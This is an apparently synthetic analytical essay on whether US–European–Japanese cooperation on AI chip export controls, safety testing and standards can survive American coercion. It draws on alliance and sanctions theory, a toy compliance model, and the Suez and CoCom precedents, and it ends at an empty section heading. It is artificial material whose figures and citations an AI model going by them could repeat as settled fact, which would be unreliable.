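# Can allied cooperation on AI chips and AI safety survive coercion within the alliance?

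## What the allies cooperate on, and what counts as coercion

The United States and its European allies cooperate on artificial intelligence in three main ways: they restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China, test powerful AI models in government laboratories, and try to keep their laws and technical standards compatible. Japan takes part in all three. No single treaty covers these arrangements, and any of the governments could withdraw. They need one another because no country has everything that an advanced AI system requires. This dependence also gives each government something to withhold. The United States, which has the most to withhold, has threatened its allies with tariffs, legal claims over their companies, and the loss of American technology.

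### Who holds each step of the supply chain

American companies, Nvidia above all, design most of the processors used to train and run large AI models. They use design software from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, or from Siemens EDA, an American business with a German owner. Nvidia has no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory placed beside them.

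TSMC depends in turn on machines it cannot build. To make a chip, a factory coats a silicon wafer with light-sensitive film, prints a pattern on the film with light, etches that pattern into the material underneath, and repeats the process for each layer. The Dutch company ASML dominates the printing step, called lithography. Its best machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and it has a monopoly on them (Fortune, *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines*, 2024). ASML also leads in older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and print coarser circuits. Japan's Tokyo Electron dominates the machines that apply and develop the film, and it competes with the American firms Lam Research and Applied Materials in etching and in laying down thin coatings.

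ASML itself depends on others. It has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025, and one of them, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, makes all its optics and has no substitute. Without enough optics, ASML "would be materially unable to conduct its business", according to its annual report, as quoted by longform.social. The American contribution is older and more spread out. EUV grew out of research at the US Department of Energy, and ASML gained access to it in 1999 by joining a consortium with Intel and two other American chipmakers, according to the encyclopedia article *ASML Holding*. ASML still builds its EUV light sources in San Diego. ASML's *Tax Report 2025* places 21% of its research staff in the United States.

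Most finished chips go into data centres, which brings the supply chain back to America. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud services, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest models. Europe has one significant model developer, the French company Mistral AI. ASML invested €1.3 billion in it in 2025 for a stake of about 11%.

Steps like these are chokepoints because so few firms control them that the firms' governments can cut others off. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared them with nuclear technology. Many steps in the AI chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each sensitive good that nuclear exporters control.

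### What each side contributes, and what it could lose

An export control forbids selling certain goods, software or services abroad without a government licence. The Netherlands contributes to the allied controls on chipmaking equipment by licensing exports of ASML's machines. The Dutch regulations, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS in *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents*, define the controlled equipment by its technology or performance. Japan licenses its toolmakers' exports. The United States restricts Lam Research, Applied Materials and other American suppliers, and contributes intelligence about Chinese buyers.

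If the Dutch stopped enforcing their export controls, China could buy EUV machines that nobody else sells, and American toolmakers would be giving up Chinese orders for much less effect. If the Americans stopped, ASML would bear a substantial commercial loss while its American counterparts resumed sales to China. Asia accounted for €28.1 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, and the United States for €4.1 billion. China was the largest single market, ahead of South Korea at 25% and Taiwan at 22%, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. The controls also differ between countries. Washington has pressed the Dutch government to stop the servicing of machines already in China, which includes maintenance, spare parts and software updates, but the Dutch reportedly still allow it.

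Joint testing of AI models is more lopsided. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2024, Belfield listed an international network that also included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the European Union. Testers need access to a model before its release, sometimes deep access, and for the strongest models only American developers can grant it. The allies contribute staff, test methods and a second opinion. If American cooperation ended, European institutes could still test models already on sale, but they would learn of dangers at the same time as everyone else. If the allies withdrew, CAISI would lose a check on its work and some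 of the labour, a real loss but one that is easier to bear.

The allies are somewhat more evenly matched on rules and standards. A technical standard is a published specification, for instance of how to measure a model's reliability, that companies follow by choice or to show that they comply with a law. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and a market that American firms want to sell in. Its standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the detailed standards. The United States contributes through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the companies that know the systems best. If the two sides stop cooperating, developers face duplicate tests, Europe loses some of the expertise behind its rules, and Washington loses influence over the terms on which its companies trade. American export law partly protects this work by exempting less sensitive technology that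 engineers share to write a standard they intend to publish.

### How American law reaches a machine built in the Netherlands

Washington does not depend wholly on Dutch consent, because its export rules also apply to conduct and companies in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, administers these rules. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out when a foreign product falls under American jurisdiction. Two tests matter for a Dutch machine.

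BIS applies the de minimis threshold to the share of a product's value that comes from controlled American parts and software. For most destinations, including China, the product is exempt under this test if that share is 25% or less. The limit is 10% for a few embargoed countries such as Iran, and for some goods any controlled American content subjects the product to US controls.

The foreign direct product rule depends on how a product was made. A product with no American parts can fall under American law if American technology or software was the direct basis for it, or for the factory equipment that produced it. Each version of the rule pairs a list of products with a list of destinations or customers, and a sale must match both. Press accounts often confuse this rule with the de minimis test, which depends on the share of American content. Bits&Chips (2023), a Dutch trade magazine, wrote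 that the foreign direct product rule had spared ASML because items with under 25% American content were exempt, but that exemption belongs to the de minimis test.

If ASML sold a DUV scanner to a Chinese chip factory for €60 million, and controlled American parts made up €9 million of that, the American share would be 15%. The scanner would fall outside American jurisdiction under the ordinary threshold, but the same machine bound for Iran would fall within it.

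The threshold drops to zero if the scanner is one of ASML's less advanced immersion models, the NXT:1970i or 1980i, and the customer makes advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) introduced this change, so any controlled American part is enough to require an American licence. The zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. ASML (2024) announced that it would now apply to the Dutch government for these licences and no longer to the American one.

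Finally, suppose the scanner is a more advanced model and ASML has replaced every American part. It still contains chips, which were very probably made with at least one American tool. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), that is enough for the rule to apply. BIS treats even one chip as a warning sign that the machine is covered, and the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. In practice, the rule covers almost any modern machine on the list that is going to China.

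However, American jurisdiction over a sale does not always mean that the seller needs an American licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires none when the seller ships from a listed country, or from one with equivalent controls, unless the seller has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The list has 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not South Korea or Taiwan. So ASML needs only a Dutch licence for this sale. But the list is an American regulation, which BIS introduced through a rule that took effect three days before its official publication. If BIS removed the Netherlands from the list and judged Dutch controls not to be equivalent, the same scanner would need an American licence. The MATCH Act, American legislation built around a 150-day deadline for allies, also targets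 the allies' dependence on this exemption.

A Dutch firm that ignores the American rules risks a BIS order denying it American goods and technology. A manufacturer with a San Diego plant and thousands of American staff could hardly operate under such an order. A Dutch licence doesn't excuse the firm, because each country's rules apply independently.

American jurisdiction over AI chips has no comparable exemption for allies. The version of the rule for advanced processors applies to shipments "to any location worldwide", so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a buyer in Germany falls under American law, whether or not BIS requires a licence. Another version covers the trained weights of some AI models. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company, notes that BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the policy behind that provision, the AI Diffusion Rule, but the text remains in the regulations.

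### Coercion, persuasion, payment and plain restriction

Coercion means threatening or inflicting harm on another government to make it change a policy. Much of what allies call coercion lacks either the harm or the demand.

As far as the record shows, the first American effort to keep EUV machines out of China relied on persuasion. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (January 2020) drew on people familiar with the campaign. One of them said the Commerce Department had audited ASML's EUV machine and found it under the 25% threshold, so Washington could not block the sale itself. American officials held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch, and in July 2019 the White House gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the machine. ASML's export licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch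 government did not renew it. Fortune later attributed the outcome to American rules, which conflicts with Reuters' account. Reuters mentions no threat, and reports that Washington might lower the threshold appeared only in November 2019, after the licence had lapsed. A weaker ally may still feel threatened when no threat is spoken, though, and anonymous sources on the stronger side are not the most likely to report one.

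By 2024 the United States was threatening allies explicitly, if the press reports are right. Van Gerven (2024), in *Reuters: ASML exempt from upcoming US export rule update*, recalled a Bloomberg report that the Biden administration might invoke the foreign direct product rule unless allied governments tightened their own restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, a later head of BIS, threatened unilateral action if countries including the Netherlands and Japan did not fall in line, according to Bits&Chips' *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*. Both episodes involve a demand and a harm that depends on whether allies comply. The zero threshold of 2023 is harder to classify because nobody had to make a threat. The regulation itself contained the condition, since any ally could recover control over its own licences by adopting the American list. It therefore fits the definition, even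 though ASML described the Dutch change of 2024 as technical.

An incentive also comes with a condition, but the ally ends up better off if it accepts and no worse off if it refuses. Whether an offer is an incentive or a threat therefore depends on what the ally had before. Belfield proposes that only countries with certified AI oversight should be able to import the most advanced chips, and calls access to those chips an incentive to take part. It is an incentive for a country that could not buy them before, but a threat to a European ally that already buys them freely and would lose that access unless it complied. It is also doubtful that an exemption from a rule Washington has just written counts as an incentive, since the ally faced no such rule before.

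A government can also impose restrictions that harm an ally without demanding anything from it. Suppose Washington held back a new chip from every foreign buyer because American data centres were short of it. European companies would suffer, but no decision in Paris or Berlin would release the shipment. A useful test is whether the ally could do anything to end the harm. If it couldn't, the restriction is not coercion, however much it hurts, though it becomes coercion as soon as somebody demands something in return for lifting it.

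European law defines coercion more narrowly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, allows the Union to retaliate when a foreign country applies or threatens measures "affecting trade or investment" to obtain or prevent a particular act by the Union or a member state. A threat to withdraw troops would meet the general definition but not this one. The Union must also weigh the measure's severity, whether it is part of a pattern, whether the foreign country is acting on a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. The last two considerations favour Washington on chip tools, because it can point to China's military and to years of talks with the Dutch. They would help it much less if it threatened tariffs over something unrelated to security.

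## What alliance theory predicts when a stronger ally threatens a weaker one

A government deciding whether to give in to an ally's threat usually relies on that ally for other things, above all defence, and will have to deal with it again. Political scientists have some well-developed ideas about this choice, though much of their evidence comes from disputes between enemies or from the years before 1914.

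### Abandonment and entrapment

Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes two fears that pull an ally in opposite directions. Abandonment means the partner leaves the alliance, or stays in it but fails to help when needed. Entrapment means being drawn into a partner's conflict over interests one does not share. Easing one fear tends to worsen the other. Loyal support makes the partner less likely to leave, but it makes the partner's quarrels harder to avoid.

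The choice also affects the opponent. Firmness towards it reassures a nervous ally but may provoke a fight, while conciliation may calm it but leaves the ally unsure of the alliance's value. Snyder illustrated this with the decade before the First World War, which ended with Germany backing Austria-Hungary against Serbia, partly to avoid losing its last dependable partner among the great powers.

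For the Netherlands, entrapment is mainly a commercial risk. China was ASML's largest market in 2025, so a Dutch government that adopts every American restriction gives up sales and invites Chinese retaliation. If it refuses, it risks abandonment, which could mean losing American technology or having reason to doubt American protection. Fear of abandonment gives the United States leverage even when it makes no explicit threat.

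*Alliance politics*, Snyder's later book, examines twenty-two episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914, concentrating on Austria, Germany, Russia and France. The age of this evidence matters for the comparison because governments then could threaten to change sides, and Italy did change sides in 1915. Nobody expects the Netherlands to align itself with China, so European governments have less bargaining power than Snyder's allies did. Their realistic alternative is hedging, which means staying in the alliance while spending money to depend on it less.

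### Why allies threaten each other less and concede more

In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Daniel Drezner (1999) argues that whether one government threatens another economically, and whether the target gives in, depends on how much conflict the two expect in future. A target that expects many more disputes has reason to resist, because a concession may strengthen the other side materially and may show that the target yields under pressure. A target that expects few disputes cares mostly about the immediate costs, so it concedes more.

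The government making the threat, which Drezner calls the sender, reasons differently. It is keen to coerce a rival even if doing so does it some harm, but reluctant to coerce a friend unless breaking off trade would hurt the friend a great deal and itself very little. Drezner's predictions combine these two calculations.

| Effect of breaking off trade | Few future disputes expected, as between allies | Many future disputes expected, as between rivals |
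|---|---|---|
| Hurts the target far more than the sender | Large concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Hurts the target only slightly more | No threat | Minor concessions |

He opened the book with two cases. The United Nations sanctions on Iraq from 1990 had nearly universal support and cost the country roughly half its pre-war national product, yet Saddam Hussein stayed in Kuwait until an army drove him out. In 1991 the United States, acting alone, refused to give Israel $10 billion in loan guarantees unless Israel stopped building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir would not agree and lost the 1992 election. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted the freeze and got the guarantees.

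The Israeli case is imperfect support for the theory because the government that received the threat refused, and a different government made the concession. Israel also did not yet have the guarantees, so the American offer was arguably closer to a conditional reward than to a threat.

Drezner (1998) tested the argument statistically in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* and found strong support for it. In the book, Drezner added case studies of Russian pressure on other former Soviet republics and of American efforts to stop nuclear programmes in both Koreas. The Korean cases are useful because Washington wanted much the same thing from an ally and an enemy. South Korea gave up its programme in the 1970s, while North Korea went on to test a weapon in 2006.

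Most sanctions scholars of the time thought that economic pressure hardly ever worked. Some held that governments impose sanctions to satisfy voters who want action, and that the target's leaders use the foreign threat to rally support. Others saw sanctions as signals that work only when backed by military force. Drezner replied that both groups had studied the famous cases, which mostly involve enemies. In a database of 116 episodes, more than 35% counted as successes even on the strictest definition. However, the political scientist Robert Pape argued that many cases in the database were wrongly coded.

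The signalling objection is weaker between allies, since Washington will not use military force against the Netherlands over lithography machines. But the stronger ally could withdraw its protection, and that possibility also acts as a background threat. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an ally gave in to the tariff or to the fear of losing protection.

Drezner's prediction also has a selection effect. If governments threaten allies mainly when they expect to win, a high success rate among those threats is a poor guide to how well threats would work if a government issued them freely. Frequent threats would also change the expectation of future conflict, on which his argument depends.

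### Using threats to build a coalition

Washington's demand on chip tools is further complicated because it wants its allies to help restrict a third country. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Lisa Martin studied this situation through 99 sanctions cases since 1945 and four detailed histories, including one on controls over high technology sold to the Soviet Union. One government usually leads, and the others would rather let it bear the costs while their own companies keep trading.

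Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, explained that the leader can overcome this reluctance by linking cooperation to something else the others care about, through threats or payments. The others must believe the threat or promise. They are more likely to do so when the leader has chosen sanctions that are expensive for itself, or has committed itself through an international institution, because breaking its word would then damage its reputation at home and abroad. Across the 99 cases, costly measures coincided with high levels of cooperation. Martin also pointed out that such data include only sanctions that some government imposed, so they leave out the occasions when everybody waited for somebody else to lead.

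American controls on Lam Research and Applied Materials fit this account reasonably well. Washington is asking the Dutch to give up Chinese orders while its own firms do the same, which makes it easier to believe that Washington is serious.

A coalition won in this way may not last. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, noted that repeated statistical tests had found either no link or a negative link between international cooperation and the success of sanctions. He traced the problem to enforcement. Governments agree to take part, then face pressure from their exporters to drop out, and each one that does gives the rest a reason to follow.

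His main illustration is the American grain embargo on the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. In January 1980 Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community, the other large exporters, promised not to exploit the embargo. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and in April the two countries signed a five-year deal. Australia and Canada then increased their own sales. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million metric tons that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981.

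Drezner found that international organisations prevent much of this unravelling. They can compensate members that lose trade, reassure each government that the others are holding firm, and give ministers an excuse to resist their own exporters. No such organisation supports the allied chip controls, which is a reason to expect similar problems. But very few countries can sell advanced lithography machines, whereas dozens can sell grain. A smaller group is easier to monitor, though a single defection would do more damage.

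Drezner's statistical result may not settle the question, which Navin Bapat and T. Clifton Morgan later reexamined using a newer database than his, according to PoliSciData.

### Control over hubs

Martin and Drezner mostly treat economic power as something one country holds over another through their trade. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) looked instead at the networks that carry money, goods and information. Many networks grow unevenly because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, until a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

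To exploit a hub on its territory, a government needs laws and agencies that can give orders to the companies that run it. Where hubs lie in several countries, their governments have to act together. Farrell and Newman tested these expectations on SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks exchange payment instructions, grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The United States needed European agreement to collect data from SWIFT or exclude countries from it. American jurisdiction over the internet's hubs allowed surveillance without anyone's consent, but American law gave Washington no way to order other states cut off from the network.

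Applied to AI, the theory suggests that Washington will bargain with allies over lithography machines but make decisions about models alone. The most important lithography company is Dutch, so Washington needs either Dutch agreement or a legal claim that can replace it, which the foreign direct product rule provides. The companies that build the strongest AI models and run the largest clouds are American, so Washington does not need any ally's help there.

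Farrell and Newman's two detailed case histories are a modest test of their argument, which they call a plausibility probe. Drezner (2020) warned in his introduction to *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, a volume on their argument, that commentators had started calling everything a weapon, including ordinary trade disputes that involved no network hub. Some apparent successes also look worse with time. China withheld rare-earth minerals from Japan in 2010, which weakened its ability to coerce in the long run. American sanctions nearly bankrupted the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, an outcome the Trump administration had neither expected nor intended.

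The more serious objection is that once a government exploits its hub, others start looking for a way around it. As Drezner observed, others join a network partly because its central power has never exploited it. Farrell and Newman describe two earlier cases. Germany developed wireless telegraphy in response to Britain's hold on undersea cables. SWIFT, which later became a chokepoint itself, began as a defence by European banks and some American ones that feared depending on a messaging system owned by the New York bank that later became Citibank.

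Drezner expects technologies that require huge fixed investments to be harder to displace, and few require larger ones than advanced chipmaking. A European government may therefore resent its dependence on a stronger ally for many years before it can do much about it.

### A simple model of compliance and hedging

These arguments fit into one small model, which is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented. A weaker ally complies with a demand when

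c + f ≤ p × s + r

The left side is what the weaker ally loses by complying. Here c is the loss from the demand itself, for instance in Chinese orders, and f is the damage from looking pliable in later disputes. The right side is what the weaker ally loses by refusing, which is the chance p that the stronger ally carries out its threat, multiplied by the resulting harm s, plus any reward r that the weaker ally would forgo.

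Suppose that c is 4, f is 1, p is one half, s is 12, and there is no reward. The weaker ally loses 5 by complying and an average of 6 by refusing, so it complies. Now suppose that the stronger ally makes new threats every few months. The weaker ally begins to think that each concession invites another demand, and f rises to 3. It would now lose 7 by complying and still an average of 6 by refusing, so it refuses, even though the demand and the threat are the same as before.

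The example illustrates Drezner's point about conflict expectations, except that here the threats themselves raise the expectation of conflict. It also shows roughly what would restore compliance. When f was 1, the ally complied as long as it thought the threat was at least 42% likely to be carried out. With f at 3, that threshold rises to 58%. If the stronger ally has bluffed a few times, p will fall when it needs to rise. A reward of 1, however, would be just enough to restore compliance, which is a reason to expect governments with credible side payments to need fewer threats.

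The terms c and s also capture Snyder's two fears. Entrapment raises c, and the prospect of abandonment raises s, possibly by a great deal if the weaker ally believes its defence is at stake. This may explain why European governments put up with demands they would reject on purely commercial grounds.

Hedging reduces s in advance. Suppose the ally can spend 8 now on alternative suppliers, and that this halves the harm from 12 to 6 in any year it occurs over the next five years. If the harm occurred every year, the hedge would save 30 in total, so it pays only if the yearly chance of harm is above 8 ÷ 30, or about 27%. An ally that puts the chance at 5% expects to save 1.5 and should not hedge. At 30% it expects to save 9, so the hedge is worth buying.

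So threats can make hedging worthwhile even if the stronger ally never carries them out, as long as they raise the weaker ally's estimate of the risk. An ally that refuses every demand and thinks half of all threats are real passes the 27% threshold for hedging once it expects a threat in slightly more than half of all years.

Once successful pressure has led the weaker ally to hedge, that ally is also harder to coerce. Refusing now means an average loss of 3, while accepting even the first demand would mean a loss of 5, so it would refuse. To get it to accept, the stronger ally would have to convince it that the threat was at least 83% likely to be carried out.

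The model omits the sender's own losses and assumes that a government acts as a single decision-maker, although the Israeli case suggests that an election can matter more than any calculation. It cannot establish how much halving Europe's exposure to American AI technology would cost. It also covers only one ally at a time, but much depends on what the others do.

### Why allies rarely punish their leader

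If several allies refused together, each could expect less harm, and together they could threaten some in return. Allies seldom do this, though not necessarily because they approve of the leader's conduct. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), written about American pressure on Denmark over Greenland, offers a clear account of why they so seldom refuse together.

Adl and Williams start with a two-player game. Under the payoffs they chose, the United States does better by applying pressure whatever Denmark does, and Denmark, once under pressure, does better by yielding than by accepting a deadlock. Their next game is more interesting because every other NATO member decides whether to stay quiet or help Denmark through public condemnation, sanctions, diplomatic pressure or military reassurance.

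Allies deciding whether to help the threatened member are in an assurance game, in which each player is willing to act if it is sure enough that others will too. A member that helps benefits from upholding the rule against coercion within the alliance and from having stood by a partner. It also bears a share of the burden of confrontation, and that share shrinks as more members join. A member that stays quiet avoids this burden, but its embarrassment grows with the number of others who act. The game has two stable outcomes, one where nearly every member helps and one where none does. Between them is a tipping point, the number of others who must act before it makes sense for the next member to join.

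In an invented example that ignores embarrassment, the gains from helping add up to 4, the gain from staying quiet is 2, and the total cost of confrontation is 10. A member acting alone ends up at minus 6. With four others, its share of the cost is 2, so it ends up at 2, the same as if it had stayed quiet. Joining is clearly better only with at least five others, or at least ten if the total cost is 20. Adl and Williams also give a shortcut formula for the tipping point, but it can be far from the exact answer. If, in the first set of numbers, 3 of the 4 comes from upholding the rule and 1 from standing by a partner, the formula gives eight, while the exact answer is four.

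Acting against the offender is likely to be hard when it is the alliance's leader, which can retaliate against each critic and normally carries most of the burden of enforcement. Members close to Russia have particular reason to keep quiet, because speaking out would risk their own protection. A government can therefore strongly oppose American pressure on Denmark or the Netherlands and still do nothing, while thirty others make the same calculation.

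Martin's work on sanctions describes a similar contagion effect, in which each participant makes participation more attractive to the next. Argentina's grain deal shows the reverse, in which one country's refusal to participate makes participation less attractive to others.

Adl and Williams also ran a simulation in which eight language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada over 3,604 games of five rounds each. Escalating moves, such as military posturing or economic pressure, rose from 10.7% of actions to 28.6% when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, and fell back to 10.9% when it stressed international law and self-determination. In the test closest to the tipping-point theory, they expected Russia, cast as a spoiler, to make the other players escalate more, but escalation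 was lower with the spoiler (16.1%) than without it (22.2%). They explained this afterwards as consistent with their framework, so it is unclear what result would have counted against it.

A worse problem is that the data include many mock runs. Of 3,615 archived game files, only 2,185 are classified as the output of real models, 1,160 as mock runs, and the rest as uncertain. The main results use the English-language games, which include 317 mock runs. Even data from real models alone would measure how language models play governments in a scripted crisis, and would not be evidence of what governments do.

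The game is still useful because it suggests what would make joint resistance more likely. One member can act first and visibly accept some of the burden, which is how Adl and Williams interpret Denmark's 42 billion kroner of new Arctic defence spending. Members can also decide jointly, as they do under the European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, which spreads the burden across the Union and spares each government the risk of acting alone. But enough governments must first agree to use the instrument, and each can still hope that the others will reach the required majority without its vote.

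## Cold War precedents: Suez in 1956 and the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982

Washington coerced its allies several times during the Cold War, with uneven results. In 1956 it forced Britain and France to leave Egypt within weeks. In 1982 it tried to stop European companies from equipping a Soviet gas pipeline, but gave up after five months. The same governments' joint system of export controls against the Soviet bloc outlasted both disputes.

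### Suez: sterling, oil and a deadline

On 26 July 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, the international consortium that had run the canal for nearly a century. Britain, France and Israel planned to take the canal back by force. Israel invaded the Sinai on 29 October, and British and French forces attacked Egypt two days later. President Eisenhower opposed the operation, and on 2 November the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution calling for a ceasefire and withdrawal.

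Boughton (2001) explains in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* that Britain's weak point was its currency. The Bank of England held the pound at $2.80 by spending its dollar reserves to buy pounds. It tried to keep those reserves from falling below $2 billion, because it assumed that traders would take a lower figure as a sign of coming devaluation. Britain earned more abroad than it spent that year, but its reserves drained because people were selling pounds before they lost value. This was a crisis of confidence that a large enough loan could end.

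Harold Macmillan, the finance minister, had counted on American friends for that loan. George Humphrey, the US Treasury secretary, replied that Washington would help once Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". Britain could draw modest sums from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) almost automatically, but anything large needed American support. Humphrey could therefore put pressure on Britain simply by withholding help it badly needed until it changed its policy.

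Oil added to the strain. Egypt had blocked the canal with sunken ships and saboteurs in Syria had cut the pipeline from Iraq, so Britain had to spend scarce dollars on replacement supplies from the Americas. Eisenhower held back an emergency plan for shipping oil to Europe. Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, quotes him warning against "being too quick in attempting to render extraordinary assistance". He released the plan at the end of November, when a British withdrawal was in sight.

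Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November. By the same site's account, Macmillan had told colleagues that the country would have "no dollars left by the end of the week". He was wildly exaggerating. Reserves had started the month at around $2 billion, and on 4 December he told Parliament that they had fallen by $279 million in November, according to Time. But he was right to fear the release of the November figure, which would show reserves below the floor. He expected to lose the exchange rate unless he could announce a rescue at the same time.

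Macmillan had also misread the American demand, which was for withdrawal and not only a ceasefire. On 22 November he sent Humphrey a telegram, reproduced in the National Archives' *Suez and the United States*, that blamed the losses mainly on political causes and on Britain's role as a banker to other countries, but it changed nothing. The cabinet then promised to have all troops out by 22 December, and on 3 December Macmillan's emissaries went to find out what the United States would offer in return. Humphrey repeated his objections to a large loan, then abruptly proposed one. Britain would draw $561 million from the IMF at once and have another $739 million on call. The total of $1.3 billion equalled its entire quota, the subscription that determines how much a member can borrow.

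The IMF's rules forbade lending to cover a "large and sustained" flight of capital, which was more or less what Britain faced, but the board approved the loan with only Egypt abstaining. The loan was also cheap. A Treasury minister put the interest and charges at just under £7 million for the drawing and £660,000 a year for the standby, or about £9 million over three years (Hansard, 1959).

Suez fits the compliance model well, in which an ally weighs what it would lose by giving in against what it would lose by refusing. Giving in was humiliating, but refusing would almost certainly have forced Britain to devalue the pound on a known date. The threat was believable because Washington could carry it out by doing nothing. Humphrey could also offer a reward, which had to be large enough to convince the markets. Britain had little reason to expect such demands every few months, so looking easy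 to pressure mattered less.

The same financial pressure would have had far less effect on France. The franc was not convertible, so speculators could do little to it, and the IMF lent to France, Israel and Egypt in the conventional way. Boughton's totals imply about $300 million for the three combined. France left Egypt because it could not continue the joint operation without Britain.

### Opposite reactions in London and Paris

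Macmillan became prime minister in January 1957 and worked to repair relations with Eisenhower, whom he met in Bermuda that March. But Brock, in a thesis at Emory University, found that the Americans began the reconciliation. In 1958 Congress changed the law so that the United States could share nuclear weapons designs with an ally that had already made substantial progress of its own, which in practice meant Britain. In 1962 President Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles for its submarines.

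France drew the opposite conclusion. It had begun secret work towards a bomb in 1954, and after Suez the government of Guy Mollet gave the programme firmer backing. France tested its first weapon in the Sahara in February 1960. Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, asked for an equal share with Washington and London in directing the alliance and did not get it. In March 1966 he announced that France would leave NATO's integrated command and told allied headquarters and foreign troops to leave the country. France remained a member of the alliance but spent heavily to depend on it less, a clear case of hedging.

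Suez was only one cause of France's break with NATO's command, which came ten years later. The war in Algeria, West German rearmament and de Gaulle's own convictions also contributed. Still, Britain and France had suffered the same defeat, so American pressure alone can't explain why they reacted so differently. One plausible reason is that Britain later received American nuclear help that France did not, though Britain had also had its own bomb since 1952 and was a more natural partner. In the terms of the model, Britain accepted a greater loss if America ever turned on it again and judged this unlikely, while France thought the chance high enough to be worth insuring against.

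### CoCom: export controls without a treaty

In 1949 the United States, Britain and France, joined by other European states, set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the communist countries. It began work in Paris in January 1950 and closed in 1994. By 1989 its members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia, according to Mastanduno. The members broadly shared a purpose. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO relied on better technology because it could not match the Warsaw Pact in troops and tanks.

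CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement at all. The fullest description is *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Members kept three lists, of munitions, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses, and decided everything unanimously. A government could request a one-time exception for a company that wanted to sell an embargoed item. Delegates considered these requests at weekly meetings, and one objection was enough to block a sale. A government could also declare a national interest and allow the sale anyway, but this happened only about a dozen times in thirty years.

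In the early years American aid held the group together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was larger than the aid. The Battle Act of 1951 called for ending aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods, but no president ever ended aid under it. The exceptions procedure helped presidents avoid this, because an approved exception gave them grounds to certify that aid should continue.

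Members asked for exceptions often and usually got them. In 1977 CoCom rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. Approved sales rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Although the United States was the strictest member, it made about half the requests, because American companies made most of the computers that communist buyers wanted.

Cheating is harder to measure, because members accused one another freely with little firm evidence. The British raised their plan to sell Harrier jets to China directly with other governments, and American businessmen complained about French semiconductor technology that had reached Poland. The motives are clearer. European officials accepted controls on weapons but thought Washington called too many civilian goods strategic. They also suspected it of delaying decisions to help American sellers. The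 rules required an answer within 18 days, with some extensions, and the United States had the worst record of meeting that deadline. A French official complained that members blocked sales of whatever they could not yet make themselves, then changed their minds once they could.

Even so, officials in Bonn, Paris and Tokyo wanted CoCom to continue, in large part because of its unanimity rule. No majority could impose a new restriction on an unwilling government, so the burden of complying seldom exceeded what each member would accept. In return, Washington accepted a shorter common list than it wanted. That list had grown to 285 items during the Korean War and fell to 118 by July 1958, while the United States kept a longer list of its own. CoCom also gave ministers an excuse to refuse sales, as Drezner's work on international organisations would predict. If China pressed Japan for ships or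 aircraft with obvious military uses, Japanese officials could blame the list.

### The pipeline

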